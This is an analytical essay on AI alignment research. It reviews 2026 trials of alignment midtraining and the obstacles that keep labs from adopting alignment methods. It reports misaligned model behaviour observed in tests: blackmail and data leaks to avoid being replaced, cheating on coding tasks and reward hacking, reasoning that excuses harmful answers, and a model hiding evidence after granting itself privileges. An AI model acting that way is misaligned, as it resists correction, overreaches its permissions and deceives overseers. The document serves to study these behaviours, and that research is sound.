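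Having authors inside a company may help a method get adopted, but it does not explain the difference, because debate also began at OpenAI. None of the four adopted methods came only from outsiders. Even inoculation prompting, which had the largest outside contribution, had a parallel team that included Anthropic staff. But outsiders can succeed without an inside author. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler way of training on human preferences, came from Stanford researchers in May 2023, and Meta used it in Llama 3 less than a year later. Anyone could try it on an open model, and it did not need a separate reward model.

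These comparisons rest on a small and biased sample. The four adoptions in the table all took place at OpenAI or Anthropic, which publish a lot of safety research, and outsiders know of them because those companies had reasons to describe them. Companies seldom describe methods they tried and dropped, so Anthropic's account of its synthetic dilemmas is unusual. The traits that the adopted methods share, such as low cost and a simple explanation, might therefore be traits of methods that companies like to talk about. The sample also includes only one unadopted method, so we cannot estimate how much any of these traits raises a method's chances of adoption.

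## What happened when alignment midtraining was tried in realistic pipelines?

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published trials of alignment midtraining, and outside groups tested it on models with 4 billion to 550 billion parameters. Some trials succeeded and others failed. The published failures are unusual, because developers seldom describe methods that disappoint them. Nobody planned the trials as a series, but together they are the closest thing AI has to the public record of a weather testbed.

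### The idea

A base model's training text includes a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction and news stories to research papers on AI safety. Much of it describes machines that deceive people, seize power or resist being switched off. When a developer tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model may base its behavior on these descriptions. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

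Kutasov and colleagues found signs of this in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4. They gave it a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved much more often when that AI had a name other than Claude. They think that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about AI in pretraining.

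Alignment midtraining is meant to change those expectations. The developer writes down how the AI should behave, and another language model turns this into thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters, office memos and short stories. The base model then trains on these documents as it did in pretraining. Developers usually mix in ordinary text so that the model keeps its general abilities.

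Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught the same information better than example conversations did. Their explanation is that a base model has already learned most of its facts from documents. Training it on conversations in which an assistant states unfamiliar facts may instead teach it that the assistant makes things up.

### The first result and OpenAI's trial

Tice and colleagues published their study in January. They wrote 4,174 questions, each of which offers an AI a good and a bad course of action. For 2,671 of them, they also had language models write documents about AIs in similar situations, with about 2,800 good examples per question. Bad choices fell from 45% to 9% on these questions, and from 40% to 6% on the other 1,503. The second group had no matching documents, so the similarity between training and test is less of a reason to doubt the results.

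Documents about badly behaved AIs had a much weaker effect, raising bad choices from 45% to 51% on the first set and making no difference on the second. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered bad choices on the first set from 45% to 31%, a smaller improvement than adding good examples produced.

The advantage lasted through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on examples of good AI behaviour chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with no added documents. This comparison may overstate the documents' benefit, because the safety examples in post-training mostly covered misuse, such as requests for toxic content, while the test covered deception and power-seeking. It is also hard to explain why, after post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved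 AIs did better than the one with no added documents.

OpenAI reported its trial in March. It prepared three copies of its o4-mini-sized model: one trained on 230,000 of the good examples, one on 230,000 of the bad examples, and one on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with rewards for correct answers. They ended up about equally capable.

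On the two-option questions from the January study, the three models ranked in the expected order, so the effect survived reinforcement learning on this test, though the gaps were smaller and all three scored well. The effect mostly disappeared on seven tests in a chat format. The model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples scored about the same on five of them. The model trained on good examples scored higher on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on bad examples scored higher on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on every chat test as the model with no added documents.

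The agent tests measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on coding tasks that a model cannot complete honestly. The three models' average scores on these tests were statistically indistinguishable. The model trained on good examples scored best on two tests and worst on another.

Good and bad examples did not push the model in opposite directions, as they should have if the documents worked by giving it a character to imitate. OpenAI had no good explanation, but suggested that any discussion of alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good behaviour more readily in later training. Reinforcement learning itself also raised scores on every chat test except blackmail, even though none of its tasks were about safety. Part of the gap therefore closed because the model with no added documents improved.

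### Documents that explain the rules

Those two studies used documents about AIs in general. In May, Anthropic published two studies that used documents about a particular set of written principles.

The first came from its fellowship programme. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, start from the problem that a model can draw different lessons from the same example conversations. A model trained on conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie could conclude that it should like affordable things, American things, or only cream cheese. The researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper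 art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, later repeated the cheese experiment on six models and asked a more exact question. Documents praising America might make a model more pro-American by themselves, with no help from the conversations. Let *T*(*d*, *c*) be how strongly a model shows the value, where *d* is 1 if it read the documents and 0 if not, and *c* is 1 if it trained on the cheese conversations and 0 if not. The part of the effect that needs both is

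*I* = *T*(1, 1) − *T*(0, 1) − *T*(1, 0) + *T*(0, 0)

*I* is zero if the documents only add their own fixed amount, and positive if they change what the model learns from the conversations. Of the twelve results, from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, *I* was 0.16 for American values and slightly below zero for affordability. The effect is therefore real in some models but unreliable, at least when each result comes from one training run.

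Li and colleagues also tried a more serious test, called agentic misalignment. A model working as a company's email agent learns that the company may replace it. The model has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The researchers wrote a specification for how an AI should regard its own replacement, drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and including points such as how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on documents about the specification, then on simple conversations that followed it.

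Training on the documents and conversations together cut the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. Neither alone brought the rate nearly as low. Without the documents, conversations that included reasoning about the specification, as in deliberative alignment, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Baines and colleagues measured 3% in the released Qwen2.5 model and 6% in their own retrained version, so this result is much more solid than that of the cheese experiment.

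But the documents helped less with more of the later training. When trained on up to 80,000 example conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost no misalignment with or without the documents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the documents' advantage might not last through heavy reasoning training, which OpenAI's model had gone through.

The second Anthropic study, by Kutasov and colleagues, used a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, together with fictional stories about admirable AIs. Neither kind of document was about blackmail, but together they cut the rate of blackmail in a version of the agent test from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the character set boundaries or coped with criticism. Adding about 12,000 of these stories reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, but the researchers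 do not know whether the emphasis on mental health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

They then checked whether the gains lasted by putting four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on constitutional documents, through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to reduce harmful behaviour. The three versions stayed ahead of the fourth. This was a fair test of whether ordinary safety training would make the documents unnecessary, since it gave the version without them a good chance to catch up. It did not test whether the gains would survive reinforcement learning for other purposes.

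Anthropic has used this document training in released models, so it evidently considers the method worthwhile. Other parts of the training also changed, so these models don't show how much the documents contributed.

A month later, Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* described an attempt to copy the approach on Gemini 3 Flash. Midtraining improved results on most of the four safety tests, and often added to the benefits of training on example conversations. But the team spent many staff-weeks without a positive result, and midtraining frequently caused severe losses of capability. Starting from a pretrained model worked better than starting from one that had already learned to chat. Early versions could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

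The team also found flaws that could only be seen by comparing documents. Many documents contained a character who criticised Gemini and then suddenly had a change of heart, which the researchers thought sent a muddled message. They built a tool that searches a whole dataset for such patterns. Repetition in conversations caused similar problems. After training on many examples of an assistant sensibly asking for clarification, one model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" These experiments stopped at fine-tuning, so they do not show what reinforcement learning would have done.

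### When later training disagrees

In all these studies, the training that followed the documents either supported them or was unrelated to them. But real training data contain mistakes, and some tasks reward the wrong behaviour. In September, Baines and colleagues tested what happens when a small amount of the later data contradicts the documents.

Researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Under a charter, clerks are supposed to choose mainly by qualifications and by which crew has had less work, but a clerk could instead pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fit both rules.

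When they later gave it voyages on which the two rules disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that had read unrelated text. The examples had left open which rule to follow, and the documents determined the model's choice. The team then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, so that the clerk chose the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. When asked about the charter in conversation, the model still explained and endorsed it about as well as before.

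The 164 examples were the only ones that showed which rule to follow, so a model could reasonably give them a lot of weight. In a production pipeline, many other examples would clearly support the developer's principles. However, the team also tried a mixture in which 10% of examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured the cheapest crew and the rest fitted both, and most of the benefit of the documents disappeared there too.

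Their reproduction of the Qwen2.5 agent test is closer to a production case, because nearly all its examples followed the specification.

| Share of examples that broke the specification | Misalignment with documents | Misalignment without documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The model trained on the documents was less misaligned in both cases, but the bad examples raised its misalignment by 25 percentage points, compared with 21 for the other model. The documents lowered its initial misalignment but didn't make it more resistant to the bad examples. When 20% of examples broke the specification, its misalignment returned to 67%, about where Qwen2.5 had been before any of this training.

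The team also tested rules that appeared in the documents but never decided the outcome of an example. This matters because developers cannot demonstrate good behaviour in every situation a model will face. The charter had seven rules for choosing a crew, and the examples covered five. On voyages that depended on the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. In a second invented setting, a programming language with eight unusual rules, examples of four rules made GLM-4.5-Air less likely to use the other four. It used them 75% of the time after training on the documents, but 50% of the time after 1,024 examples.

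*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested a stronger conflict in November. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on a five-rule constitution, using documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether its answers followed the rules. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking one of the rules by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

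After 60 steps of training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, while the models trained on a constitution did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the rates differed little. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%. The rate rose about as slowly in a model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm, so the delay did not come from that rule.

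The training also made the models more likely to reason, before giving a harmful answer, that their rules did not apply. The models with a constitution did this for 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, the reason was that a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". In a second experiment, which rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models with a constitution again learned to cheat, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. But they still cheated less than the original model on tasks unlike those in training.

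### Why the results differ

| Study | What the documents were about | Training afterwards | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs behaving well in invented situations | Fine-tuning and preference tuning | Yes, on two-option questions |
| OpenAI | The same | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning | Clearly only on two-option questions |
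| Li and colleagues | A specification and its reasons | Conversations that follow the specification | Yes, on agent tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning against harmful behaviour | Yes, on agent tests |
| Baines and colleagues | A charter for invented clerks | Examples, 2% of which broke the charter | Mostly not |
| Khursheed and colleagues | A five-rule constitution | Training that supported it, then training against it | It slowed the change |

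#### What was measured

The two companies' results partly agree. OpenAI confirmed the January result on the two-option questions. In the blackmail scenario, its good examples did better than both the bad examples and no documents, the same direction that Kutasov and colleagues found. The companies disagree mainly about whether the benefit extends to other agent tests. Anthropic's main tests covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, while OpenAI's covered quieter kinds of rule-breaking and cheating. Anthropic does not claim that its documents would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

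Any of the positive results, including Anthropic's, could also be inflated. OpenAI warns that a model trained on thousands of documents about AIs facing temptation may simply get better at recognising a test.

#### What the documents contained

The January documents each showed an AI choosing well in one situation, while Anthropic's explained a whole set of principles and the reasons behind them. Some evidence suggests that explanations matter. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases when its specification only listed the rules, and in 2% when it also explained them. But Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between constitutions with and without reasons once later training worked against them.

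Worked examples inside the documents seem to matter more. Baines and colleagues replaced those in the charter documents for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with the same amount of general description. The original documents had raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, but the versions without worked examples raised it to only 37%. This makes OpenAI's result harder to explain by content, because the January documents were full of AIs facing specific choices.

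It may also matter whether a document adds a belief or contradicts one. Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that learning to cheat would then do less harm to its character. The model endorsed this view even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than those of models that had not been trained on the documents (0.25 to 0.36). Documents that linked cheating to unrelated ethical opinions did work as intended. The researchers conclude that documents can add an association but are less effective at replacing one the model already has. By this reasoning, facts about Claude, a named character, should be easier to teach than a new view of AI in general, but nobody has tested this directly.

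#### Whether safety training followed

OpenAI's trial included no safety training. If documents work by changing what a model learns from good examples, the trial lacked the step they depend on. The Qwen results give this explanation some support, because documents followed by suitable conversations worked far better than documents alone.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the January base models improved with no post-training, and Anthropic's models blackmailed less after fine-tuning on fairly generic conversations. Documents can evidently change behaviour without much safety training, but without it the effect may not last through a long period of reinforcement learning.

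#### The kind of reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning supported the constitution at Anthropic, trained unrelated skills at OpenAI, and rewarded breaking the rules in the November experiment. The documents worked best at Anthropic and worst in the November experiment, as one would expect.

Baines and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the training method matters even when the tasks are the same. They trained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on crew assignments in which the choice that followed the charter was also the cheapest. After supervised fine-tuning, a model that had read the charter documents followed the charter clearly more often than one that had not. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 percentage points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the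 charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The experiment used one model and one invented task, but it resembles OpenAI's result more than any other outside study does.

#### Scale

Neither the size of the model nor the number of documents explains much of the difference in results. OpenAI used 340 million tokens of documents and Li and colleagues only 41 million, yet the smaller set had the larger effect on agent tests. In the charter experiments, no quantity of documents had an effect on the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, and the effect was greater in larger models. But increasing the documents for GLM-4.5-Air from 190 million tokens to a billion raised its resistance to conflicting examples only from 13% to 17%.

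Larger models do not always respond better either. O'Brien and colleagues used midtraining to teach models that unsafe behaviour belonged only in a specially marked context. This worked on a 120-billion-parameter model but not reliably on 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family. The researchers attribute the difference to sensitivity to training settings. Such sensitivity would also explain why Google DeepMind needed so many attempts, and it means one failed trial is weak evidence against the method.

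The most likely explanation therefore combines three factors. OpenAI's documents had no safety training to build on, its reinforcement learning did nothing to reinforce what the model had learned from them, and its tests covered more kinds of misbehaviour. The documents' content may also have contributed, but the evidence for that is less consistent.

### An experiment that could decide

A developer could separate most of these explanations with six training runs. It would train one copy of a base model on the January documents, a second on documents explaining its own principles, and a third on the same amount of unrelated text. It would then put each copy through the same reinforcement learning on mathematics and code in two separate runs, one with its usual safety training and one without. It would run both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent tests on all six resulting models.

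If only the documents about principles helped, content would be the main cause. If both sets helped but only alongside safety training, OpenAI's trial would have failed because it left that training out. The quantity *I* from the cheese experiment would measure this dependence directly, with safety training in place of the cheese conversations. If neither set helped in any run, reinforcement learning for capability would be the likely cause, and Anthropic's gains might depend on the kind of reinforcement learning it used. The developer would need to repeat each run a few times, because Jose and Stastny found that chance alone produced large differences between runs.

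### What the early trial was worth

OpenAI's trial used a ready-made dataset and took place within about two months of the January paper. Until then, the best public evidence was the January result on two-option questions, which a developer might have taken as a forecast of how an AI agent would behave. Researchers learned from the trial that such questions were a poor guide to agent tests. They also learned to compare good examples with bad ones, which had revealed that the content of the documents had less effect than it appeared to. Baines and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both cite the trial to explain why they tested later training so thoroughly or chose midtraining at all.

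But the trial would have been a poor basis for rejecting the method. Anthropic was already using a related method when OpenAI reported that this one had little effect. Anthropic has applied its version to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which existed by January, since Tice and colleagues used it to write their test questions. At the National Hurricane Center, a result like OpenAI's would probably have led to a deferral and another season of tests. OpenAI responded in much the same way. It called the findings early and negative, said it remained interested in other versions, and listed documents about a model's specification among the things to try next.

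The trial also brought the two sides together, as the weather testbeds did. Tomek Korbak, first author of OpenAI's report, co-authored the September study by O'Brien and colleagues with several members of the team whose documents OpenAI had tested.

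## What stops alignment methods from being adopted?

Outsiders know of few published alignment methods that have had a trial like OpenAI's. Researchers attribute this to cost, conflicts with the rest of training, limited access, secrecy, poor incentives and having no one to maintain a method. Others think that most methods don't work well enough to be worth adopting. Nobody has counted how many methods each obstacle stops, and much of the evidence comes from people describing their own workplaces.

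### Cost

Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to use a safety method if it barely reduces a model's capabilities and is simple to implement, so they advise researchers to design methods for existing training pipelines. They did not test this claim, but it is consistent with the methods companies have said they use.

An alignment method can need little computing, as one version of their own shows. They gave a base model a short extra stage of training on 500 million tokens of alignment documents, mixed with the same amount of text from midtraining. At the speed of their full training runs, this stage would have taken roughly 36 chip-hours, or about $73 at the price the Olmo team used, not counting the cost of writing the documents. After post-training, the model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen about ten times as many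 document tokens throughout training.

The loss of capability is harder to judge. This version's average benchmark score was only 2 percentage points below normal, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53% to 47%. A developer whose customers compare models on such tests might reject a method because of its worst result, even if the average drop is small.

Companies consider more than computing costs when deciding whether to adopt an alignment method. Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of models. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said the people who decide what goes into a production model consider whether a method solves a problem they care about, what side effects it has, how much it adds to the cost of running the model, and how hard it is to implement. He thought people often forgot the last of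 these.

His example was an imaginary version of Gemini in which engineers find the model's internal representation of being ethical and turn it up. This would add very little computation, but engineers would have to change the highly optimised code that runs the model. Other teams that use the code would have to check whether the change affected them. Adding examples to the fine-tuning data causes much less trouble, which helps explain why the methods known to be in production mostly change data, labels or prompts.

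Whether a developer adopts a safety measure can depend on more than its cost. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* contrasts two situations. A developer that shares a safety researcher's concerns but is in a hurry should choose the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. A developer under pressure from governments, the public or its own staff will choose measures that satisfy those people, so how easy a measure is to explain or verify may matter more. Redwood offers this as a way of thinking about the problem and does not test it against past decisions.

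### Cheap methods can fail together

If developers adopt only cheap methods, they may end up with several that fail in the same circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this danger. AI companies increasingly talk of defence in depth, using several protections so that one may hold when another fails. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in 10 billion cases, but if the same conditions defeat all ten, the chance is still 10%.

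Real methods probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that conditions that defeat every method occur with probability *c*, and that otherwise each method fails independently with probability *r*. The chance that all of them fail is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) *r*ⁿ

If *c* is 5%, adding more methods cannot bring the risk below 5%. To reduce it further, a developer needs a method that still works under those conditions.

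Dung and Mai judged seven alignment methods against seven failure modes. One is that a method costs more than developers will pay, so they don't use it. The other six are extreme or sudden gains in capability, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, emergent misalignment, tasks that are as hard to check as to do, and alignment training that generalises in dangerous ways.

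| Method | Would cost deter developers? | Other failure modes that apply, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | No | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI | No | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | 6 |
| Debate | Unclear | 5 |
| Representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity for concepts such as honesty | No | 2 |
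| Iterated amplification, in which people split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and train a model on the results | Yes | 1 |
| Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear |

The three methods at the top of the table fit most easily into current training, but they share five of the six failure modes. The two expensive methods avoid most of them. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that researchers should often favour a method whose weaknesses differ from those of existing methods, even if it is less reliable on its own. They also want more work on combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode the two together would not cover.

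These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. Some also contradict the paper's text, where Dung and Mai warn that AIs trained by iterated amplification might deceive people or collude. Their table lists neither problem for that method, and counting both would raise its total from 1 to 3. The expensive methods may also look better because nobody had used them to train a leading model, so fewer of their weaknesses had been found.

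Methods that need few resources tend to share the same weaknesses, but this pattern also has exceptions. Representation engineering needs little computing and avoids four of the six failure modes, although some versions would require the kind of change to production code that Nanda described. Inoculation prompting needs almost no extra resources and reduces emergent misalignment, one of the weaknesses that the standard methods share. Developers can therefore reduce some shared risks with few resources, but they would need to consider how methods fail when choosing between them.

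### Fit with the rest of training

Every training stage changes the same parameters, so a method that works alone can fail in combination. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on good examples became slightly worse after post-training, when it should have improved. They attribute this to a mismatch between the risks in their documents and those in the later safety examples. Baines and colleagues found that a 2% share of contradictory examples was enough to remove most of the benefit of their charter documents.

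A method can also interfere with other goals. Nanda gave the example of a monitor that detects requests for help with cybercrime. It is useful only if it rarely flags ordinary requests, and he said that papers often omit this check.

One alignment method rarely makes another unnecessary. Tice and colleagues also tested whether their documents would prevent emergent misalignment and found that they did not, so a developer using the documents would still need something like inoculation prompting and would have to test the two together.

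Some methods do not fit the usual order of training. Dung and Mai point out that debate and iterated amplification assume a model learns its abilities and alignment in the same process, while Scientist AI would need new training objectives and perhaps a new design. Adopting one of these methods could mean rebuilding much of the pipeline.

Poor fit has better experimental support than the other barriers, because several teams have seen a method weaken or fail when they trained the model further. But these experiments cover only a few methods, mostly alignment midtraining.

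### Access

Outside researchers can't easily test for these conflicts because they don't know companies' current training recipes. Tice and colleagues relied on the Allen Institute's public post-training data and called for open datasets on the risks they studied.

Even outsiders who knew the training recipe would need the means to run it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss before releasing it, to study the worst misuse. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods rather than run their own tests, because few organisations outside the major laboratories had the infrastructure and expertise. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments. Outsiders can therefore improve such work without a large computing budget, but only if the company shows them what it is doing.

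AI companies have sometimes given outside researchers less access than they could have. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an early list of what each company had done, records that Anthropic gave some researchers free use of its models but, with one named exception, no fine-tuning or deeper access. Researchers need at least fine-tuning access to try a training method on a company's model.

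Nanda thinks outsiders should aim to produce evidence that persuades a company's safety team to finish the work. The team can use the company's models and knows which evaluations its colleagues care about, including some that are not public. He suggests contacting recent hires, who have more time than team leaders. He also praises outside groups such as Redwood and METR for talking to company staff throughout their research.

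Outsiders' lack of access is well established, but it's unclear how many good methods this keeps from being adopted. Direct preference optimisation, which came from a university, reached Llama 3 because researchers could show its value on open models. Researchers could not do the same for a method meant for problems that appear only in the most capable models.

### Secrecy

Companies don't publish all of their safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects the evidence, including a July 2025 essay in which former OpenAI employee Calvin French-Owen wrote that most of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing.

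Staff accounts differ on how willing AI companies are to publish their research. One OpenAI researcher said the company published most of its work on extreme risks, while a former employee described resistance to publishing papers that drew attention to those risks. Two Anthropic researchers said their company generally favoured publication but weighed its value against the effort and commercial cost.

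*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. These figures cover more than safety research, so they do not show that safety research fell as much. DeepMind was also taking on more product work at the time.

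The reasons for withholding safety research are mostly conjecture. The post on closed-door research suggests that a company might hide a method it considers too expensive, to avoid criticism for not using it, or keep a successful one secret so that it can advertise a safer product. It gives no confirmed case of either. Its best parallel is an interview study in which staff at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, but that study was about crash data.

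The author thinks most unpublished work probably stays unpublished for ordinary reasons. Writing a paper takes time, and a small engineering improvement may not seem worth one. Companies also have good reason to withhold details that would help people attack their models.

An unpublished method can spread only through informal contacts or staff who change jobs. Outside researchers may repeat work that a company has already done, or avoid a promising idea because they wrongly assume that companies are working on it.

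### What researchers are rewarded for

Researchers usually gain more from inventing a method than from checking one. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that AI research rewards novelty and fast publication and gives little credit for negative results or verification. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to disprove its main claim.

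Ten papers is a very small sample. When none of *n* papers has a feature, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for how common it is (by the method Navaie used) is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²)

with *z* = 1.96. For ten papers this gives 28%, so independent checks could be uncommon rather than absent. The test was also rather harsh, because a paper that introduces a result usually comes out before anyone else can replicate it. Following each paper for a few years would be fairer.

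Strauss and colleagues studied what researchers choose to work on. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies' safety research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems after release, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. Only four papers in the collection were about moderating and filtering model output, although companies widely do both.

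These percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, not only those about safety, and they measure how often papers cover a topic, not how often developers adopt a method. Strauss and colleagues identified the topics by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which can miss relevant work, and their collection lacked the full InstructGPT paper. Still, the figures suggest that few people publish research on how AI systems behave in use, where a developer would find out whether an alignment method had helped. Strauss and colleagues say this is partly because of commercial interests and partly because only companies have the data.

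Company staff have different incentives, but these can also work against new methods. Nanda said machine learning researchers tend to fix problems they can already see. When a safety problem becomes urgent, they usually add fine-tuning data and have little time to try a less proven method. He expects this approach to fail for problems such as deception, so he wants alternatives ready in advance.

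### Ownership

Someone has to maintain a method after its developers move on to other work. Documents about a constitution go out of date when the constitution changes, and inoculation prompts must match the loopholes in the newest training environments. A company that releases a model every few months has to repeat this work often, and its staff change quickly. Nanda, for example, took over his team a few months after joining, when its leader stepped down.

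*Ten people on the inside*, an earlier post by the same author as Redwood's analysis, imagines a small group of safety staff with little influence and perhaps 3% of their company's computing power. The author expects the company to remove their technique if it makes other people's work harder. Nanda likewise found it much easier to get a change accepted when his team had already written the code than when busy engineers had to build something. Google DeepMind now has a team for applying interpretability research to its products, and that team could take responsibility for such methods.

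There is little evidence that a lack of maintenance is a barrier in AI. Weather researchers could name models they were still maintaining years after forecasters began using them, but no AI developer has published a comparable account of who maintains its alignment methods or which ones it dropped because nobody maintained them.

### Are there enough methods worth adopting?

Some researchers are more optimistic about companies and think they would quickly adopt a good method, which implies that the main obstacle is a lack of methods that work. Inoculation prompting supports this view, since Anthropic said it was using the method within about two months of the first papers.

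*Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* gives two more examples from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos. Anthropic examined the model with a tool that translates its internal activity into words. When the model gave itself extra privileges and then hid the evidence, the tool's output included "cleanup to avoid detection", although the model's written reasoning didn't mention this. The tool built on a December 2025 paper from a fellowship programme outside the company. Anthropic also used a technique for measuring and adjusting representations of emotion, from a paper published only in April.

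These examples show that a company can adopt research quickly, but they are weak evidence about how quickly it would adopt training methods. Both are mainly tools for examining a model, so a mistake in using them would not damage the model or delay its training. The emotion research was also Anthropic's own, so its publication date does not show how long adoption took.

There is better evidence that good methods are scarce. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and standard alignment training failed to remove it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) presents its author's intuition that models are becoming better aligned by several measures, but too slowly for the growing stakes. OpenAI's disappointing trial of the January documents also fits this explanation, because OpenAI had the access and computing power that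 outsiders lack.

The case that adoption is the bottleneck is stronger for more familiar harms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. It describes the science on child safety and sexual abuse imagery as comparatively mature, with the main constraints being standardisation, adoption and making safeguards hard to remove. It does not say how many incidents were preventable, and it still calls for new research on alignment, control and evaluation to address the risk of losing control of AI.

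Nanda also doubts that companies automatically adopt whatever would help them. He once assumed that if a change would make money, someone would already be making it happen. At Google DeepMind he found that people were busy, and that companies generally have nobody whose only job is to look for missed opportunities. Some useful safety work met no opposition, but without the safety team it would have taken a very long time or never happened.

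#### Evidence that would separate the two views

Suppose researchers propose *N* methods, a fraction *p* pass a realistic test, and developers adopt a fraction *a* of those that pass. The number adopted is

*N* × *p* × *a*

If developers adopt 4 methods out of 100, the cause may be a shortage of good methods, with only 5 good enough to adopt. Or it may be a failure of adoption, with 40 good enough and 36 of those left unused. Outsiders would see the same four adoptions in either case.

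A developer could settle the question for its own models by recording every method it tries, the standard it set beforehand, the result and the reason for its decision, as the hurricane testbed did. If most methods that met the standard entered production within a release or two, better research would do more good than better adoption. If many met it but then stalled for lack of an owner or engineering time, improving adoption would do more good. The records would answer the question only if the tests were reliable, because a poor test could reject good methods or pass bad ones.

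Comparing companies would also help. If one company published full instructions for a method, and a second reproduced the benefit in its own pipeline but still did not use the method, a lack of good methods could not explain that decision. For known harms, investigators could sample incidents and check whether a tested method that would have prevented each one already existed. The results would quantify Bengio and colleagues' claim.

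### Does work on current models count?

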